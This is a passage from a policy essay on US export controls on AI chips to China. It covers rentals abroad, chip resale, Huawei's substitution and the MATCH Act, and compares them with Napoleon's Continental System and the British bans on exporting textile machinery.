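Suppose a chip lasts five years and investigators take a year to discover a forbidden user. If the chip has been smuggled to Shenzhen, the buyer will probably use it for all five years, but if it is in Johor, the tenant loses access for the last four. Slow detection makes arrests a weak remedy for smuggling, but it is much less damaging when the user rents chips abroad.

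Cutting off access has limits that seizure does not. Weights that the customer has already downloaded stay in China after the account is closed. A customer who pays month by month also loses little, whereas a merchant whose cargo the Royal Navy seized lost everything he had paid for it. Most of the loss falls on the operator, who borrowed money to buy the servers and now has to find another tenant.

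Operators may find other customers without much trouble. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so Chinese rentals were under 5 percent of the total. Stan reports that Asian data centres are courting American customers and that rents for the B300, a recent Nvidia chip, have fallen by only about 7 percent in a month. Individual companies have suffered more. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

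The US government also can't close an account in Johor itself. It relies on operators who want to keep buying American chips, and it threatens that supply fairly openly when it warns existing providers about future export restrictions. An operator who is leaving the business anyway has less to fear. The 90 days run until 17 February 2027, which gives customers time to finish their current work. In 90 days, 10,000 H100s could repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run more than seven times.

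An operator who loses Chinese tenants may also sell the chips. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s have come up for sale since the rule took effect, many of them first meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Most may go to honest buyers, but the article cites a vendor in Shenzhen who told reporters that he also sells to Russians and Iranians. A chip that a Chinese company used openly in Malaysia might end up in China, where officials can no longer cut it off.

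Prices may already reflect some of this pressure. Downing reported in early November that the black-market price of a rack of B300 servers had surged to $2.8 million. The less powerful cards that Chinese companies could legally buy were also running short, so Nvidia's limits on renting were at most part of the cause.

### Does renting keep China dependent?

Supporters of allowing rentals can make the same argument about dependence as supporters of selling H200s, and add that the chips stay out of China and that the United States can have the service withdrawn in a crisis. The Chinese military would presumably hesitate to run secret programs on foreign machines. Beijing can block imports, which weakens the case for selling H200s, but it has a harder time stopping its companies from logging in to computers abroad. So far it seems fairly relaxed about such use, since it told companies to keep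 most of their licensed H200s outside the mainland.

Opponents reply that the controls exist to deny China computing power, and a chip in Johor provides as much of it as one in Shenzhen. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called remote access one of the "dangerous export control loopholes China has been exploiting for years". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025, which was never enforced, had already addressed part of the problem. It warned cloud companies that helping foreign customers train certain advanced models carried a substantial risk that the weights, being digital, would cross borders without a licence. The November 2026 rule removed the control on weights that this warning depended on, so BIS now restricts access to the chips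 but not the export of weights trained on them.

The dependence argument is fairly strong for running models but weak for training them. A company that uses chips in Malaysia to answer its users' questions needs those chips every day, so losing them would hurt it immediately. Once a company has trained a model there, though, it can take the model home and does not need the chips again until it trains another. A high threshold that covers large training clusters but not smaller rentals is therefore a reasonable compromise, although BIS does not defend it on those grounds.

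BIS will review licence applications case by case, so it could still approve large rentals for running models. Chinese companies may be reluctant to rely on these rentals, because Washington has just restricted a service that BIS had treated as outside its export rules for nearly 18 years. Any company planning a data centre for 2028 has to consider whether the rules could change again.

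## Substitution: what a cut-off economy learns to make

A Chinese company that cannot import enough Nvidia chips can smuggle them, rent them abroad, or buy chips from Huawei, which designs the most widely sold Chinese AI chips. *Substitution* means making at home what a country can no longer buy abroad, or using something else instead. A new industry, unlike a smuggling route, may outlast the ban.

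### A ban as a protective tariff

A tariff makes a foreign good more expensive, which lets home producers charge more for their own. A ban has the same effect, except that smugglers rather than the treasury collect the difference. Let p be the lawful price of the foreign good, m the markup at the forbidden destination, and c the cost of making something equally good at home. Home production pays if

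c ≤ m × p

Smuggling adds to the supply and so lowers m. If dealers could deliver as many Nvidia chips as anyone wanted at 1.5 times the lawful price, few buyers would pay Huawei more than that for the same computing power. When American officials stop smugglers, they therefore also help Huawei sell its chips.

The trade-off is only partial, because smugglers rarely have enough stock for everyone. They can also help home producers by bringing in machines and parts.

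### French cotton under the Continental System

Napoleon's ban on British goods protected some parts of France much more than others. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) uses this difference to test whether protection made cotton spinning grow. Machines had transformed spinning in Britain, but French mills were far behind. By one estimate, France had 900 spinning jennies in 1790 and Britain had 18,000. The working-paper version (Juhász, 2015) reports that machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as in London on the eve of the ban.

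Before the wars, British goods reached northern France by a short sea crossing. Once Napoleon closed the coast, smugglers took them through Heligoland, Gothenburg, Gibraltar or Malta and then overland. Juhász reconstructed these routes from *Lloyd's List*, a newspaper that recorded ships' movements, and worked out the cheapest path from London to each French department, or district, counting a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land. On this measure, the average distance to London rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. The increase was largest in the north-west and much smaller in the south.

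Spinning expanded most where the distance had increased most. Across the French Empire, the number of spindles, the rods onto which machines twist the thread, rose from about 380,000 in 1803 to 1.4 million in 1812. The two leading departments in 1803 were around Lyon, but by 1812 two on or near the Channel had replaced them. Juhász compares a department a quarter of the way up the ranking of trade-cost increases with one three-quarters of the way up. The gap in trade-cost increases predicts extra spinning capacity about equal to the average department's total in 1812.

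Spinning declined in every department along the Spanish border, where British yarn could still get in, and modern firms there went bankrupt. This is good evidence for the trade-off between leakage and substitution, because the mills being compared were under the same government and the same ban. Wool and leather, which Britain and France traded less, showed no similar pattern, so a general boom in the north is unlikely to explain the difference.

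The effect lasted for decades. Each extra spindle that protection had produced by 1812 led to two or three in 1840 and five or six in 1887. French spinning as a whole grew about threefold by 1840 and fivefold by 1887, so the protected departments roughly kept their lead. They also had higher industrial output per person in 1860, but Juhász finds no clear effect from 1896 onwards.

These results compare regions, so they do not directly show how large the whole French industry would have been without the ban. France also went on excluding British cotton cloth until 1860, as the pseudonymous economics blogger pseudoerasmus points out in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument* (2016). By the late 1850s French spinners produced about 40 percent as much per worker as British ones, roughly the British level of 1830. French prices were about 25 percent higher even though wages were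 more than a third lower.

Juhász replied that France would hardly have moved into factory production so early without protection. Its cotton exports grew after 1815 and made up 7.5 percent of all French exports by 1828. The two positions are compatible, because France could have gained a large industry that remained about thirty years behind the leader.

### Beet sugar and other wartime industries

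Beet sugar had a worse start. The war had cut France off from Caribbean cane, and in March 1811 Napoleon began a campaign to grow beet instead. He ordered farmers to plant 32,000 hectares, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Blame Napoleon for Our Addiction to Sugar*. Seed was scarce, farmers did not know the crop, and some beets rotted on the way to the factory. *THE SUGAR-BEET INDUSTRY* (2023) reports that only 158 of the 334 licensed factories were working in the 1812–13 season. The figure of more than 300 factories in popular accounts may be a count of licences. The abstract of *La bataille du sucre ou la défaite méconnue de Napoléon Ier* says the campaign failed except in a few regions, including the Nord and the area around Paris.

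When cane sugar returned after 1815, the beet sugar industry disappeared from Europe except in France. A few French factories survived behind import duties and improved their methods, and growers later bred sweeter beets. By about 1880, beets supplied around half of the world's sugar. Napoleon's policy had kept that industry alive, though someone judging it in 1816 would have called it a waste.

American cotton spinning grew quickly during Jefferson's embargo and the restrictions that followed. In his 1810 report on manufactures, Albert Gallatin counted 15 mills built before 1808, with 8,000 spindles. By the end of 1809 there were 31,000 spindles, and he expected 80,000 by 1811. British cloth poured in after the peace of 1815 and many of the new mills closed, which helped persuade Congress to pass a protective tariff in 1816. Joseph Davis and Douglas Irwin find in *Trade Disruptions and America's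 Early Industrialization* (2003) that the disruptions hardly changed the overall growth of American industry but may have permanently moved resources from shipbuilding into cotton.

A wartime industry was most likely to last if its costs fell before cheap imports returned or if the government continued to keep them out. Both were partly true of French cotton. Chinese chipmakers can probably count on continued protection, since Beijing itself now limits imports of American chips.

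### Machines without mechanics

Napoleon's ban on British yarn helped French mills, while Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery was meant to hold them back. A country that cannot buy a finished good has more reason to make it, but it still needs the tools and skill to do so.

French officials understood this well before Parliament banned the export of cotton machines. *ON EARLY TECHNOLOGY TRANSFER*, published by ERIH, a network of industrial heritage sites, describes John Holker, a Lancashire Catholic who worked for the French government for several decades. Holker gathered samples of British tools and products and tempted experienced workmen to France, and Parliament responded with several of its bans. According to Juhász, the French crown paid the wages of at least 100 foreign workers in machine building. A Toulouse mill owner recruited 12 engineers from Britain, and firms in other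 towns later hired four of them.

Samuel Slater's career in the United States shows how much one skilled person could add. Moses Brown's firm in Rhode Island had bought copies of British spinning machines but could not get them to work properly. Slater had apprenticed in Derbyshire under Jedediah Strutt, a former partner of Richard Arkwright, who invented the water frame. He left England in 1789 without drawings because they could have given him away. He rejected most of Brown's machines, built new ones from memory with local craftsmen, and had them spinning by water power in December 1790. The machines smuggled to Philadelphia in 1783 had never run for lack of someone like him.

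But Americans still had only 15 mills by 1808, nearly two decades after Slater began. They had the skill to produce, but British competition limited how much they could produce profitably. France had also recruited British mechanics, yet spinning took off there only when the ban made British yarn expensive. Jeremy, in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, similarly attributes the timing of Philadelphia's new technology to a mixture of market forces, technical limits and people's efforts to help or hinder the transfer.

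The British bans became harder to defend as the technology changed. Jeremy's *Damming the Flood* (1977) concludes from the Board of Trade's records that the policy grew more contradictory and less enforceable, despite the officials' ingenuity. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution* adds that, by Jeremy's account, crucial knowledge moved from individual artisans to small specialist teams and then into machine tools, while the government was slow to give more weight to machines and blueprints.

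By the 1830s, Britain's export controls on machinery were plainly contradictory. Parliament had let artisans emigrate since 1824, so a mechanic could legally go abroad and build a machine that he could not legally ship there. The Board of Trade also licensed exports of many machine tools, which foreigners could use to make their own spinning machines. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, had been building textile machinery in what is now Belgium since 1799, and his family's works became one of the largest machine makers in Europe. British machine makers complained that they were losing sales to such rivals because of the ban. Cotton manufacturers still wanted to keep the machines at home, but a parliamentary committee sided with the machine makers in 1841, and Parliament repealed the ban in 1843.

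It is uncertain how long the ban delayed foreign mills. pseudoerasmus doubts that the ban explains French backwardness, because people evaded it and because New England, which faced the same ban, adopted some advanced machines before Lancashire did.

### Chinese AI chips in 2026

Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the export controls, according to Jensen Huang, quoted in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share was 34 percent and Huawei's was 28 percent, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

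According to the IDC data reported in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in those six months, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Nvidia's shipments fell 44 percent to 678,000. The chip businesses of Alibaba and Baidu had 7 and 4 percent of the market, and Cambricon and Hygon had 5 and 3 percent. These four and Huawei together had 47 percent. Smaller Chinese makers would add to that, and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, puts the domestic share above half.

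This confirms the age-of-sail prediction that a country under a ban makes some of what it cannot buy. But the shares are based on the number of chips, not their power, and Chinese chips are weaker. The table uses the makers' own specifications, with processing power in trillions of 8-bit operations per second and memory speed in terabytes per second.

| Chip | Processing power | Compared with an H100 | Memory speed |
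|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1,979 | 1 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 4,500 | 2.3 | 8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2025) | 1,504 | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR (planned for early 2026) | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

If Huawei shipped some mixture of its two chips, the shipments had the computing power of roughly 290,000 to 430,000 H100s. In six months, Huawei thus shipped around half the computing power that smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's central estimate. Nvidia's shipments cannot be converted in the same way because IDC does not say which models they included or whether it counted the banned B200 and B300.

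Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (2025), SemiAnalysis compared a Huawei system of 384 chips with an Nvidia system of 72. The Huawei system had about 1.7 times the computing power but drew almost four times the electricity, so it used about 2.3 times as much electricity per calculation. Electricity is fairly cheap in China, so this is a smaller handicap there than in Singapore, but it still fits the expectation that substitutes cost more.

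Some of Huawei's output also relied on foreign manufacturing. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend processor dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits, for buyers that turned out to be shell companies for Huawei. Each 910C needs two dies, so that was enough for about a million chips. This leakage made substitution easier, as smuggled tools had for French and American mills.

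Memory is another limit. BIS restricted the sale of fast AI memory to China in December 2024. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), SemiAnalysis expected memory to hold back Huawei's output once its stockpile ran down. The shipments of early 2026 show that Huawei still had a good deal of memory, but they don't show how much came from the stockpile and how much from new Chinese factories.

### Chipmaking machines and the MATCH Act

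Only ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed to draw the finest patterns on a chip, and the Dutch government has never let it ship them to China. Chinese factories use older immersion machines and have to expose the same layer several times to draw comparable patterns. The extra steps raise costs and ruin more chips.

Restrictions on these machines limit the number and quality of chips Huawei can make, whatever customers will pay. Restrictions on Nvidia's chips help Huawei, because without foreign competition it can sell almost anything it makes. A government that bans a finished good therefore has reason to control the machines that make it too.

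ASML's machines are also much harder to copy than a spinning jenny, which cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages. An EUV machine costs around $200 million and contains about 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. Even so, the Slater problem has returned. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. The prototype generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. The United States has its own version of the artisan ban. Its October 2022 rule requires American citizens and residents to get a licence before helping advanced Chinese chip factories.

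The MATCH Act would tighten the restrictions on chipmaking equipment. According to *Roundup* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the US government would have 150 days to judge whether allies had adopted comparable limits on selling and servicing it. If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to equipment from those countries. The act would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

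The bill was still before Congress in early December 2026, and its supporters had tied it to the annual defence bill. The Dutch government was trying to have it removed. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that trade ministers from Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting in Brussels on 30 November. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". CoCom's members argued over much the same issue in the 1980s.

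ASML also argues that cutting off China would speed up the development of Chinese machines, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The company has an interest in saying so, since China provides about a fifth of its revenue this year, but the logic is the same as for yarn and chips. Chinese toolmakers gain customers when ASML has to leave. The ban on servicing is different because it could also reduce what existing factories produce, and a Chinese company might need years to learn to maintain machines it did not design.

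### Do the controls cause the subsidies?

Martín Espejo's *How Denial Funds the Capacity it is Meant to Block* (2026), a note for the trade-monitoring group Global Trade Alert, takes the argument about substitution furthest. Espejo first argues that the Continental System forced continental Europe to make the textiles, sugar and dyes it had been importing. The note then charts Chinese subsidies alongside the restrictions that members of Pax Silica, a US-led technology coalition formed in late 2025, have imposed on China in the same industries since 2017. Espejo argues that each marked tightening of restrictions precedes a visible increase in subsidies.

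Martín Espejo concedes that the chart does not prove causation. It is also weak evidence of a close match in time. Both lines are cumulative counts, which can only rise, so any two policies that governments kept adding to would appear to advance together. Many entries give only the year, which makes it hard to tell whether a subsidy came before or after a restriction. The counts also give a small local grant the same weight as a national fund.

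China's effort also began before the period on the chart. The government set up its first national chip fund in 2014, with about 139 billion yuan, and in 2015 its Made in China 2025 plan called for much greater self-sufficiency in chips. American officials later cited such plans as a reason for restrictions, so the subsidies also helped prompt the controls. A second fund of 204 billion yuan followed in 2019, after Washington had restricted sales to Huawei, and a third of 344 billion yuan in 2024. The funds may have grown because the controls encouraged Beijing to spend more, or because an existing plan became more expensive.

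The controls probably changed demand for Chinese chips more than they changed the government's ambition to produce them. Before 2022, a Chinese AI company had little reason to buy a worse chip with less familiar software, however much money the government gave its maker. Scarcity gave it one, as it had for buyers of French yarn. Beijing has since added to that scarcity with its own import limits, so the fall in Nvidia's share in 2026 can't be attributed to American policy alone.

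### What a delay is worth

Supporters of the controls can accept all this and still think the delay worthwhile. Their best evidence is that Huawei's chips fell further behind Nvidia's after Huawei lost lawful access to TSMC's factories in 2020. The Ascend 910 of 2019, which TSMC made, had about 82 percent of the 16-bit processing power of the A100 that Nvidia released the next year. The 910C of 2025 had about a third of that of Nvidia's B200. Nvidia might have pulled ahead anyway, but Huawei's loss of lawful access to the world's best chip factories is hard to dismiss as a cause.

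The comparison favours controls on manufacturing more than controls on chip sales, because sales controls also give Chinese chipmakers customers. Whether Washington would find a sales ban worthwhile despite this drawback depends partly on timing. Suppose a ban means that China stops needing foreign chips in 2030 instead of 2035. Someone who thinks the AI systems of the late 2020s will matter most might accept that, while someone who expects a rivalry lasting decades might not.

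Juhász cautions in *Testing the infant-industry argument* (American Economic Association, 2018) that companies now move technology and people around the world far more easily than in the nineteenth century, which is a reason to expect faster catching up. Controls on chipmaking equipment and engineers are an attempt to stop that movement. China also has eager commercial buyers, which Soviet chipmakers lacked. But French spinners had eager buyers too, and four decades after Waterloo they still produced less than half as much per worker as the British.
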